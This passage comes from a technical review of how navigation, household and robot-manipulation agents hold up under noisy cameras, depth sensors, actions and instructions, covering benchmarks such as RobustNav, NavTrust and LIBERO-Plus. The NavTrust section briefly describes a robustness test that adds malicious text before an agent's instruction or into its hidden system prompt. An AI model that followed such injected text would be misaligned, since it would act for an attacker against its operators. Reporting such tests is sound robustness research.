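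On the text version of ALFWorld, this raised success from 77.6% to 88.8%. Jev had looped until its steps ran out in all 30 of its failed tasks, and the substitution recovered a net 15 of them. In MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching objects, success rose from 39% to 62%. Loops therefore caused some of Jev's failures, but Jev still failed 38% of the time in MapReader after the program cut excess repetitions there from 5,462 to 42.

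The timing of an interruption also mattered. Yu and colleagues had a stronger language model take over either when Jev looped or at random moments. In MapReader, Jev succeeded in 99% of tasks with help during loops and 74% with help at random moments, although the stronger model took about the same number of actions in both conditions. Help during a loop could last two actions rather than one, which may have contributed to the difference. False observations also arrive at random moments, so they are probably an inefficient way to break a loop.

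Loops can also be a symptom of a model that can't find a useful next step, in which case stopping them helps little. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that complete tasks by calling software tools. Across six models, runs with loops failed 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.4% for runs without them. Training the small model Qwen3-8B to stop looping cut the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same training raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%. *TIDE* (2026), a study of how agents improve during a task, likewise concludes that reducing loops is necessary but not sufficient.

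### Alpha: a perceptual fault too small to matter

Perceptual errors changed what the model did in the Lockbox, but in Joy (2026), *Alpha*, they were too small to affect the outcome. Joy compared a language model, Llama-3, with a scripted planner on one task, picking up a red block with a simulated robot arm and placing it in a marked zone. Both planners faced the same faults with the same random seeds. The table gives the number of successful runs.

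| Fault | Runs per planner | Scripted planner | Llama-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated block position | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Target moved out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated position and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Llama-3 succeeded in 44% of all runs and the scripted planner in 64%. The difference comes entirely from the corrupted plans. Llama-3 writes its plan as structured text, which Joy damaged before the robot read it. The scripted planner doesn't produce such text, so this fault couldn't affect it. Without those runs, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60, or 55%, and they succeeded and failed in the same runs.

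Joy concludes that physical and perceptual faults affect the two kinds of planner equally, but the experiment was very unlikely to find a difference for perceptual faults. The only perceptual fault was an outdated block position, which occurred alone in 15 runs and with a slipping grip in 5. Joy intended delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so at every intended severity the planner read a position from when the block was still settling on the table. That position was 2.5 centimetres too high, which was within the roughly 3.5 centimetres that the gripper could tolerate. The scripted planner may not have received this error at all, because Joy describes that planner as reading the true coordinates directly.

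All 15 runs succeeded, but they were close to repetitions of one trial, with the same model settings and the same size of error, so they provide little evidence about other blocks or larger errors. If the runs had been independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would be about 80% to 100%. The equal result under a slipping grip is unsurprising, since the random seed determined when the grip slipped and neither planner could try again. A position error larger than the gripper's tolerance, or a red block labelled as blue, would test whether the planners handle bad perception differently.

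### When noise costs success and when it interrupts a bad policy

The results of PRISM and the Lockbox appear to contradict each other because the two corrupt different kinds of information. Deleting an object from PRISM's list also removes every action that involves the object. The agent must spend steps finding it again, and if the recogniser never lists it, the task may be impossible. In the Lockbox, a false report may waste a step, but the model can still try any of the four parts, so it can still solve the puzzle.

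How much perception errors hurt an agent also depends on how well it uses correct information. An agent that acts sensibly on what it perceives does worse when its perception gets worse. In the simulated Lockbox, GPT-4o did better with nearly worthless reports than with accurate ones, so errors had little room to hurt its performance.

Random behaviour is also safer in the Lockbox than in many household tasks, because the solver can undo a bad move. Yu and colleagues included cooking games in which one wrong action can permanently ruin an ingredient. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action. When it took over from Jev only during loops, the pair won 83, and all 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. An agent that acts on false observations in such a game could lose the same way before it gets stuck in a loop.

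Noise can both help and harm agents in the same experiment. Lim and colleagues found that some PRISM agents moved back and forth between two or three rooms until they ran out of steps. A missing object might occasionally interrupt that pattern while making other tasks harder. The measured drop in performance would then understate the harm from missing information.

Adding a rule against repeated actions to both experiments would help separate the effects. If false reports help in the Lockbox only by breaking loops, they should stop helping once the rule is in place, and any remaining effect should be harmful. In PRISM, the rule should make the harm from missing objects easier to measure. The strongest current models may not need the rule on easier tasks. Yu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each completed all 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks in text, which leaves no failures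 for noise to prevent.

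## RobustNav and NavTrust: corrupted cameras, depth sensors and instructions in navigation

The navigation benchmarks RobustNav and NavTrust corrupt sensor readings, so the agent has to interpret the damaged image. In PRISM and the Lockbox simulation, the errors entered after the camera, in an object list or a report. NavTrust also corrupts written instructions, which allows a rough comparison of noisy text and noisy vision in the same agent.

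### What each navigation task needs from the camera

In the simplest task, the agent has to reach a coordinate, such as a point five metres ahead and two to the left. A position sensor gives the agent the distance and direction to the goal at every step, so it needs the camera mainly to avoid walls and furniture.

In the second task, the agent has to find an object of a named type, such as a television. It isn't given the object's location, so it has to explore, recognise the object when it comes into view, and stop beside it.

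The third task is to follow a written route, such as "leave the bedroom, turn left at the stairs and stop by the sofa". The agent has to match these words to what it sees and track how much of the route it has completed.

### RobustNav's corruptions and scores

Chattopadhyay and colleagues released RobustNav in 2021 with the first two tasks. Their agents were small networks trained by trial and error, not language models. The researchers trained them on clean images in 60 simulated apartments and tested them in 15 others, over about 1,100 episodes per task.

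RobustNav includes seven visual corruptions. Five have severity levels from 1 to 5: low light, motion blur, defocus blur, spatter (dirt or water on the lens) and speckle noise (grain that is stronger in bright pixels). The other two are a cracked lens and a field of view cut from 79 to 39.5 degrees.

There are also four motion corruptions. The agent may move or turn too far or not far enough, by a constant amount or one that varies randomly at each step. It may drift 10 degrees to one side as it moves forward, or a motor failure may disable its left or right turns.

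The table gives success rates in per cent, with graded corruptions at severity 5. The first column gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, the agents' image network, at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs.

| Corruption | Naming objects in photographs | Coordinate: colour | Coordinate: colour and depth | Object: colour | Object: colour and depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
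| Cracked lens | 57.7 | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Narrow view | 45.4 | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Low light | 35.8 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Spatter | 19.7 | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 21.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Defocus blur | 9.4 | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 18.6 |

Depth images almost eliminated the damage in the coordinate task. A depth image shows where the walls are, which is most of what this agent needs to see. Depth helped less in the object task, because a television and a framed picture can have nearly the same shape. With depth, the object agent kept 52% to 68% of its success rate without corruption under every corruption except the narrow view, where it kept 28%.

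Chattopadhyay and colleagues corrupted only the colour images, so these results depend on the depth sensor working perfectly. The results show that a second, undamaged source of information helps an agent, but not how well the agent performs when its depth sensor is noisy.

Motion corruptions other than motor failure lowered the colour-only agent's success rate by at most 6 points in the coordinate task and less than 2 in the object task. Motor failure cut it to 20.6% in the coordinate task and 4.2% in the object task. An agent that can't turn left could make eleven 30-degree turns to the right instead, but these agents had not learned to do so.

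### Why blur ruins recognition but not navigation

The corruptions that hurt navigation most were different from those that hurt image classification most. With motion blur, ResNet-18 kept only 14% of its accuracy at naming objects, but the colour-only agent kept 97% of its success at reaching coordinates. Spatter and the narrow view hurt the agent more than several corruptions that were worse for the classifier. Across the seven corruptions, the two sets of scores had almost no rank correlation (0.04).

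The difference can't come from the image network, because the classifier and the agent used the same one. It could come from the images, since ImageNet photographs look unlike simulated apartments. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested an object detector trained on images from a similar simulator, and spatter and low light hurt it about equally, cutting its accuracy score from 62.9 to 8.0 and 6.6 respectively. The agent succeeded almost three times as often in low light as with spatter.

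The most likely reason is that the tasks need different information. Naming an object can depend on fine texture, which blur destroys. To reach a coordinate, the agent must tell open floor from obstacles, and their large shapes remain visible despite blur. Spatter covers parts of the floor and may look like an obstacle, while a narrow view hides objects beside the agent, such as a table it is about to hit.

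An agent also gets many views, so it may recover from a misleading image by looking again from elsewhere. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tested how much four agents that follow written routes depend on any particular view. They blurred the images in the agents' memory, starting with the oldest. Success fell by 1 to 9 points when half of the images were blurred, and by 20 to 43 points when 90% were. The success rates are consistent with a set of 134 episodes, so the smaller losses could be due to chance, but the larger ones are too big for that. Old views seem largely redundant until few clean ones remain.

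More steps also give an agent more chances to fail. With spatter, RobustNav's colour-only agent reached 75% of the nearest coordinates, 19% of those at medium distance and 10% of the farthest. Without corruption, it reached at least 98% at every distance.

Finally, an image may contain enough information for the task but look unlike anything in the agent's training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this by training agents with rewards for about 166,000 more steps in the corrupted environments. Success with spatter rose from 33.6% to 91.8%, so most of the original loss was due to unfamiliarity rather than missing information. With the narrow view, success rose from 42.5% to only 72.9%, which suggests that cropping removed something the agent needed. The agents apparently trained in the test apartments, so they may also have learned the layouts.

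In the object task, corruption also affected the decision to stop. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues ended each episode as soon as the agent had the target in range, success rose by 7 percentage points with clean images and by 14 with defocus blur and drift combined. With that combination, the agent succeeded in under 5% of episodes when it had to decide when to stop, so it reached the target far more often than it stopped there.

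### Do newer agents have the same weaknesses?

The most harmful corruption varies between agents, but in recent tests pixel noise did more harm than poor lighting. In *FlowDec*, Zhang and Chen (2026) applied 12 corruptions to NaVid, a VLM-based agent that follows written routes using only a colour camera. Over 1,839 episodes of R2R, a collection of English route descriptions, its success rate was 41.4% with clean images. This fell to 17.3% with fog, between 21% and 25% with three kinds of pixel noise, 29.8% in low light and 33.1% with defocus blur. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) found that HAMT, another agent that follows routes, coped best with low light and worst with speckle noise.

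Zhang and Chen suggest that NaVid's training images included varied lighting and motion blur but not fog or heavy noise, although they didn't retrain NaVid to check. Their suggestion matches the effect of extra training in RobustNav.

Still-image tests of newer models don't predict these results well either. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that VLMs answering questions about images were most sensitive to spatial distortion and resampling, but pixelation, a form of resampling, was one of the milder corruptions for NaVid. The models differ, so this comparison is looser than RobustNav's, where the image network was the same.

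One cause of failure, inconsistency between frames, can't appear in a test on single images. Zhang and Chen ran NaVid on images damaged by JPEG compression, then cleaned the images with a diffusion model, which generates a plausible version of each one. The cleaned images looked reasonable individually, but the same wall could look different from one frame to the next. NaVid's success rate fell from 28.0% to 22.7% after the cleaning. It relies on a history of images to judge its own movement, and a wall whose appearance keeps changing makes that harder. Consistency between frames isn't sufficient, though, because reduced contrast left successive frames almost perfectly aligned and still halved NaVid's success.

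### NavTrust: seven agents and three kinds of corruption

Jiang and colleagues released NavTrust in March 2026. Three of the seven agents it tests follow written directions. NaVid and Uni-NaVid use only colour images, while ETPNav also uses depth to build a graph of places it can reach. The other four search for named objects. PSL uses only colour images, and L3MVN, VLFM and WMNav also use depth.

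The routes come from R2R and RxR, which has longer instructions in several languages. The object searches take place in HM3D, a set of scanned real buildings. Jiang and colleagues used parts of these datasets and don't report how many episodes they ran, so differences of a few points between their scores may be due to chance.

Four of NavTrust's eight colour corruptions resemble RobustNav's: motion blur, defocus, spatter and low light. The other four are low light with sensor noise, lens flare, a black disc in the centre of the image, and frames that go black at random. The four depth corruptions are random (Gaussian) noise, missing readings, false echoes from corners and shiny surfaces (multipath), and rounding of distances (quantization). The five instruction corruptions are changes of style, capital letters, masked words, malicious text added before the instruction, and malicious text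 added to the hidden prompt that tells the model how to behave.

Colour and depth corruptions have a severity from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.5 for RxR and HM3D and to 0.6 for R2R.

### Colour images: mild changes and severe ones

Defocus, flare and spatter lowered success by about 6 to 7 points on average. Low light with sensor noise did the most harm to agents without depth: NaVid lost about 29 points on R2R and PSL lost about 31. Zhang and Chen found that NaVid lost 12 points on R2R in low light without added noise, so the noise probably caused much of the larger loss, although the two tests darkened the images differently.

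Black frames lowered the scores of the three colour-only agents by 22 to 27 points and ETPNav's by 15, but did not lower L3MVN's. VLFM was the most robust agent overall and kept an average of 94% of its clean success across the colour corruptions, while NaVid and Uni-NaVid kept 62% and 64% on RxR.

Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's robustness partly to its use of depth for mapping and partly to BLIP-2, the pretrained VLM that guides its search. Their results can't separate these causes, because VLFM also differs from NaVid in task and design. RobustNav gives better evidence that depth helps, since its paired agents differed mainly in whether they had a depth sensor.

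### How noisy depth can block every path

The table gives success rates in per cent when Jiang and colleagues corrupted depth at severity 0.5. A dash marks a result they don't print as a number.

| Agent | Clean | Random noise | Missing readings | Multipath | Rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L3MVN | 50 | 2 | 25 | 34 | 51 |
| VLFM | 50 | 0 | – | 27 | 49 |
| WMNav | 55 | 49 | – | 47 | 51 |
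| ETPNav (RxR) | 56 | 53 | 37 | 53 | – |

VLFM, the most robust agent when colour images were corrupted, failed completely with random depth noise, likely because of how it builds its map. According to *VLFM* (2023), the agent turns each depth image into a 3D point cloud, discards points too low or too high to be obstacles, and marks the rest on a flat grid. It then looks for frontiers, the boundaries between explored and unexplored space, and picks one to visit next. If it runs out of frontiers before it detects the target, it stops and fails.

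Random noise can turn bare floor into an obstacle on this map. Suppose the camera is at height $h$ and a reading of the floor is too short by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The agent then places the point too close to the camera along the same line of sight, where it appears to be above the floor:

$$\text{apparent height} = \varepsilon h$$

With the camera 0.9 metres above the floor, a floor reading that is 20% too short produces a point 18 centimetres above the floor, roughly the height of a low step. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7%, about 1 floor reading in 500 is at least that short. An image with 100,000 floor readings would then add about 200 false obstacles.

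One false obstacle in the middle of an 80-centimetre doorway can block a robot half a metre wide, because it leaves only 40 centimetres on either side. As the map fills with such points, the agent may have no open route to any frontier. Even if it detects the target, it can go to the wrong place, because VLFM also uses depth to locate the object, as *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (2024) explains.

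Jiang and colleagues report that corrupted depth warps these maps, but they don't show that blocked paths caused the failures. The rounding results are consistent with blocked paths being the cause. Rounding shifts a wall slightly without scattering points across the room, and it barely affected L3MVN or VLFM. Smoothing the noisy depth images before the agent builds its map would test this directly. Averaging neighbouring readings removes much random noise, so the success rate should recover if scattered points are the problem. Smoothing would not help much with a glass door that returns no readings.

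WMNav lost little performance, probably because its VLM uses a colour panorama to choose where to go and depth only to locate that choice in space. ETPNav's resistance is harder to explain because, according to Jiang and colleagues, it predicts its waypoints from depth alone. Yet random noise lowered its score on RxR by only 3 points. Its trained depth network may average out random errors that an explicit map would record as obstacles.

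ETPNav was much less robust on R2R, where the severity was 0.6, than on RxR. Across the depth corruptions, it kept 62% of its clean success on R2R and 87% on RxR. Rounding alone cut its R2R success from 65% to 48%. A single robustness score can therefore be misleading, since it may change greatly with the dataset and a small change in severity.

### Noisy instructions and noisy images in the same agent

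The table shows how many points the agents gained or lost on RxR when Jiang and colleagues changed their instructions.

| Change to the instruction | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Important words in capitals | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 50% masking | −12 | −21 | −28 |
| Friendly or novice style | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Professional or formal style | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |

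Misleading text before the instruction lowered the three agents' scores by roughly 10 to 30 points, and masking at 100% made their navigation nearly random.

Across all instruction corruptions, NaVid kept an average of 64% of its clean success and Uni-NaVid 58%, close to the 62% and 64% they kept when their images were corrupted. As in the comparison of EMMA with Reflexion, similar figures don't show that the agents tolerate noisy text and noisy images equally well, because the two kinds of noise have no common scale of severity. The averages also depend on which corruptions the benchmark includes. For example, capitalizing the instructions is harmless, so including it raises the instruction average, and adding another harmless change would raise it further.

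A misleading instruction also lasts for the whole episode, while a new image arrives after every movement. In addition, an instruction describes what the agent should do, not what is in front of it. These results therefore provide little evidence about how a text-only agent would cope with a false description of the room.

Unfamiliar text can be as harmful as missing text. Rewriting the instructions in formal language should preserve the whole route, but it reduced every agent's performance more than masking 50% of the text did. A language model wrote these versions, and Jiang and colleagues don't report checking that they kept the meaning. Translation had an even larger effect. With clean images, Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of episodes with American English instructions but only 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which had trained on all these languages, scored between 54% and 60%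 in each. Uni-NaVid's difficulty with Hindi resembles the RobustNav agent's difficulty with spatter, where more training recovered most of the loss.

Makowski and colleagues also corrupted both images and instructions, replacing words in the instructions with their opposites, but for the instructions they measured only how much the agents' next actions changed. That measure can be a poor predictor of success. When images in the agents' memories were blurred, CorrectNav's actions changed more as the blurring increased, yet it had the highest success rate of the four agents when 90% of the images were blurred.

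### Attempts to recover the lost success

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found no general remedy that worked without giving agents rewards in the corrupted environment. Training with random crops, shifts and colour changes raised success with the narrow view from 42.5% to 71.7%, probably because a crop resembles a narrow view. The same training lowered success with spatter from 33.6% to 23.9%. They also let agents adapt in the corrupted apartments by predicting how far an image had been rotated. This raised success with spatter to 61.1% but lowered it with the cracked lens from 82.1% to 60.4%.

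Jiang and colleagues tried three methods on ETPNav with R2R. The first added corruptions to the training images, either a new one for each frame or the same one for a whole episode. The second was distillation, in which an agent already trained on corrupted inputs guided another agent. The third added adapters, small trainable modules inside a network whose other weights stay fixed. The table shows the average share of clean success that ETPNav kept.

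| Method | Colour corruptions (%) | Depth corruptions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New corruption each frame | 89 | 67 |
| One corruption per episode | 92 | 72 |
| One per episode, more severe | 94 | 75 |
| Distillation | 93 | 85 |
| Adapters | 33 | 89 |

Without any of these methods, ETPNav kept 62% of its success under depth corruption, and adapters greatly improved on that. But the adapters failed badly on colour images, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a mismatch with the colour network. Distillation gave the best balance.

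Some of the averages combine very different results. With missing depth readings, the agent succeeded in 51% of episodes after training with a new corruption each frame, but only 25% after training with one per episode. With random depth noise, training with one corruption per episode worked better, at 59% compared with 33%. Jiang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of this variation would recur if the agents were retrained.

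The table also probably overstates how well the methods would work against unexpected corruption, because the agents trained on the same types of corruption they faced in the test, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues had advised against. The retention figures also appear to use the original agent's clean score of 65% as their base, and Jiang and colleagues don't report clean scores for the retrained agents. A method that improved noisy performance but worsened clean performance would therefore look better than it should.

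A language model rewrote each instruction in the style of the training data before the agent read it. A version of Llama 3.2 fine-tuned for this raised the share of their success rate on clean inputs that agents kept on R2R by 14 percentage points for NaVid, 20 for Uni-NaVid and 32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, with only a prompt, raised it by 3, 8 and 20 points, respectively. ETPNav gained most from both, which is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' view that it had learned from a narrow range of instruction styles.

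### Tests on a real robot

Jiang and colleagues also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. Under clean conditions, each took 25 steps to reach a goal.

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav | ETPNav after mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low light with noise | Failed | 50 | 42 |
| Black frames | Failed | 52 | 46 |
| Masked instruction | 41 | Failed | – |
| Professional style | 55 | Failed | 49 |

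The mitigation for the first two conditions was training on corrupted images, and for the last it was rewriting the instruction. Rewriting it also cut Uni-NaVid's steps from 55 to 33.

As in the simulations, the colour-only agent failed when its images were bad, and ETPNav failed when its instructions were unfamiliar. But Jiang and colleagues report step counts without success rates or the number of runs per result, so differences such as 42 steps versus 50 may be due to chance.

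## LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR: robot manipulation under perturbation

The agents in RobustNav and NavTrust can often correct a slightly wrong move. A robot arm has less room for error, because it may have to close its gripper within a centimetre or two of a mug's handle. The benchmarks LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR test vision-language-action models (VLAs) on the same simulated manipulation tasks, changing the images, the instruction, the arm or the scene.

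### From images and an instruction to arm movements

Like EMMA, OpenVLA passes image features and the instruction to a language model, which in OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA is an open model, and several later VLAs build on it. It outputs seven numbers instead of a written command, and these set how the gripper moves and rotates and whether it opens or closes. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and represents each interval as a token, so it generates a movement as a sequence of tokens, much as it would a sentence.

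Newer models output continuous numbers for several steps at once. OpenVLA-OFT predicts the whole sequence in a single pass, while π0 generates it with a separate, smaller network. The arm may carry out about ten steps before the model uses a new image. Many VLAs also receive a second image from a wrist camera, along with proprioception (the robot's readings of its joint angles and gripper position).

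The LIBERO simulator has 40 tasks in four suites of ten. In the spatial suite, the robot picks up a black bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. In the object suite, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The goal suite includes tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove. Most tasks in the long suite have two parts, such as putting both soup and cream cheese in a basket.

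Models are usually trained on demonstrations of these 40 tasks and then tested with the same cameras, lighting and furniture. A high score therefore shows mainly that a model can repeat the demonstrations under nearly the same conditions. The scores are also too close together to distinguish good models. In LIBERO-MOR, six of seven models each completed between 92.5% and 97% of 200 clean episodes, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

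### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of these tasks at a time:

| Dimension | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Camera viewpoint | The external camera moves back to as much as twice its distance, moves 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees |
| Starting pose | The arm's joints start at different angles |
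| Sensor noise | The images have motion, defocus or zoom blur, fog, or distortion like that of textured glass |
| Layout | Unfamiliar objects appear, or the target object moves or turns |
| Lighting | The light changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows |
| Instruction | A language model rewrites the instruction |
| Background | The walls, floor or table have different textures |

The next table gives success rates in percent for six of the ten models tested. The last row gives the average drop across all ten.

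| Model | Clean | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Lighting | Instruction | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
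| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| Average drop (points) | – | 62 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 23 |

On average, moving the camera and changing the starting pose reduced performance by far the most. Sensor noise came third, and changes to lighting and layout did about equal harm. The effects varied widely between models. Sensor noise lowered π0-fast's score by 10 points and UniVLA's by 70.

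Much of this variation seems to depend on whether a model has more than one camera. The five models with multiple cameras are OpenVLA-OFT, a version of it trained on all four suites together, RIPT-VLA (which builds on it), π0 and π0-fast. On average, sensor noise lowered their scores by 18 points and lighting changes by 11. Rewording the instruction lowered them by 20 points, more than noise, lighting or background changes did. The finding that rewording is milder than most visual changes therefore comes largely from the single-camera models, which performed badly on degraded images.

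Fei and colleagues also replaced images with black frames. When every image was black, success rates fell almost to zero, so the models depended on visual input. When only the external camera was black, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. The wrist camera helps explain why changes in lighting reduced their success only slightly, but the version of OpenVLA-OFT without one still kept 72% of its unperturbed success rate when the lighting changed.

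### Why viewpoint and starting pose matter so much

A VLA trained with one fixed camera can learn a shortcut from positions in the image to movements of the arm. Suppose a mug appears directly to the right of the gripper, and the model has learned that this means moving the gripper a distance $d$ to the robot's right. If the camera moves around the table by an angle $\theta$, a mug in the same place in the image is actually in a different direction. The learned movement then misses by

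$$\text{miss} = 2d\sin(\theta/2)$$

If the mug is 20 centimetres away and the camera has moved by 30 degrees, the gripper ends up about 10 centimetres from the mug. A model that then compared the gripper with the mug in a new image could try again, and repeated attempts would reduce the error to about 5 centimetres, then 3, then 1.5. If the camera had moved by more than 60 degrees, each attempt would leave the gripper farther away than before. Some of the LIBERO-Plus changes are that large, although Fei and colleagues describe the perturbations as modest.

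A changed starting pose causes a similar problem even though the image is sharp and the camera hasn't moved, so better image quality would not help. The model outputs movements relative to the arm's current position, so an arm that starts 5 centimetres too far left and repeats the demonstrated movements will finish 5 centimetres too far left. It will also pass through positions that no demonstration included.

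Adding unfamiliar objects barely affected five of the ten models, but success fell sharply when the target object was moved from its usual place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised positions instead of learning to find the object.

Extra training supports the view that moving the camera lowered success mostly because the new viewpoints were unfamiliar. Fei and colleagues trained the four-suite version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds, instructions and image noise, and with added objects. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training data contained no altered starting poses, and success with those rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. However, the training cameras could be as little as 5 degrees from the test cameras, so this doesn't show that the model would succeed from a very different viewpoint.

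A robot that explicitly locates objects should depend less on such a shortcut. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, a 2026 paper, describes an agent that takes the method for each step from a video and locates every object in its own camera images. The agent succeeded in 94.4% of episodes with a moved camera. This result fits the explanation, but it probably represents only 17 of 18 episodes, because the whole test used only about 120 variants.

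Viewpoint is still a common weakness in newer models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that six models averaged 58% success with changed cameras and 60% with changes to the robot, compared with 95% under changed lighting. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for its own model with changed starting poses but 60.9% with changed cameras. *Leap-VLA* (2026) is an exception, as its model did better with changed cameras (77.2%) than under changed lighting (53.5%).

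Even the camera scores may overstate robustness, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera and a model can fall back on an unchanged wrist view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) calls this an "unperturbed visual shortcut" and hides the wrist image during both training and testing. The shortcut appears to be large. With the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 59.7%, compared with 16.8% for its single-camera version, which has no wrist image.

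### Robust to wording, or indifferent to it?

Some of the rewritten instructions in LIBERO-Plus are hard to follow. One turns "push the plate" into "propel the flat surface used for holding food". Still, OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points from rewording. NavTrust's agents lost up to 40 points when a language model made their instructions more formal, but they had no other source for the route. In LIBERO, a robot may be able to infer the task from the objects on the table.

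Fei and colleagues first tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate in the object suite barely changed. In training, each scene in that suite has only one instruction, so a model can learn what to pick up without using the instruction.

They report a significant loss only in the long suite, which is puzzling. The ten tasks in the goal suite share one scene, and a model without an instruction shouldn't be able to tell whether the bowl belongs on the stove or on the plate. The goal-suite result needs an independent check.

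The second test gives clearer evidence. Fei and colleagues kept the scene but changed both the instruction and the goal that the simulator checked, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the model usually carried out the original task rather than trying and failing to pick up the new object. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

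The two tests can separate a model that understands varied wording from one that ignores it:

| Test | Model that follows instructions | Model that ignores them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same request in new words | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Blank instruction | Usually fails if several tasks are possible | Succeeds if the scene reveals the task |
| Request for a different object | Succeeds | Fetches the old object |

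A benchmark with only the first test can't distinguish them, and it may rank the model that ignores instructions higher. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 28 simulated tasks. ACT, a small model without large-scale pretraining, lost almost none of its success rate when they paraphrased the instruction, removed it, took it from another task or replaced it with random English words. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5, the successor to π0, lost 64% of its success rate with paraphrases, 72% with no instruction, 88% with an instruction from another task and 91% with random words. Measured by retention, ACT is far more robust to noisy text, but the researchers suspect that this is because it ignores language.

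The text of the instruction evidently influences what OpenVLA-OFT does, even though the model doesn't reliably use it to choose an object. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues kept the original instruction and added one to three distracting clauses, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 92.5% to 0.3%. They used a version trained on all four suites together, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because Fei and colleagues found that a version trained this way lost only 14 points when they reworded the instructions.

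Models can also seem robust to visual noise because they don't use part of the image. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covered the target object in the images given to six models, and average success fell by only 4 to 12 points. Some of the masks were partial or temporary, so the models may still have seen the object. Covering the gripper or the points of contact caused larger drops, of 21 to 81 points. When a change in the scene required different actions, such as opening a closed container first, no model succeeded in more than 46% of episodes. A high score with a hidden target may therefore mean the model is repeating a familiar movement.

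### Failures beyond vision in LIBERO-MOR

LIBERO-MOR has 22 perturbations, each at three levels of severity. Chen and colleagues ran each model on all 40 tasks with five random seeds, or 13,200 perturbed episodes per model. Seven models kept between 50% and 65% of the success rate they had without perturbations.

The clean scores of CogACT and AVA-VLA were a poor guide to their performance under perturbation. CogACT completed 94.00% of clean episodes and AVA-VLA completed 95.00%, a difference of two episodes in 200. With perturbations, CogACT fell 35.67 points to 58.33%, retaining 62% of its clean score, while AVA-VLA fell 45.33 points to 49.67%, retaining 52%. The next table breaks down this 8.7-point gap by perturbation type. Its last column weights each difference by the number of perturbations of that type.

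| Where the change enters | Perturbations | Average retention, seven models (%) | CogACT success (%) | AVA-VLA success (%) | Contribution to gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | 10 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 2.8 |
| Language | 4 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 43.8 | 2.1 |
| Body state | 3 | 54.0 | 56.8 | 39.8 | 2.3 |
| Action | 3 | 60.8 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 0.6 |
| Environment | 2 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 0.8 |

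Visual perturbations account for only about a third of the gap, even though they make up almost half of all perturbations. Distracting clauses alone account for roughly 3 points of the gap, because AVA-VLA, like OpenVLA-OFT, almost always failed with them. AVA-VLA would score considerably higher on a benchmark without that test.

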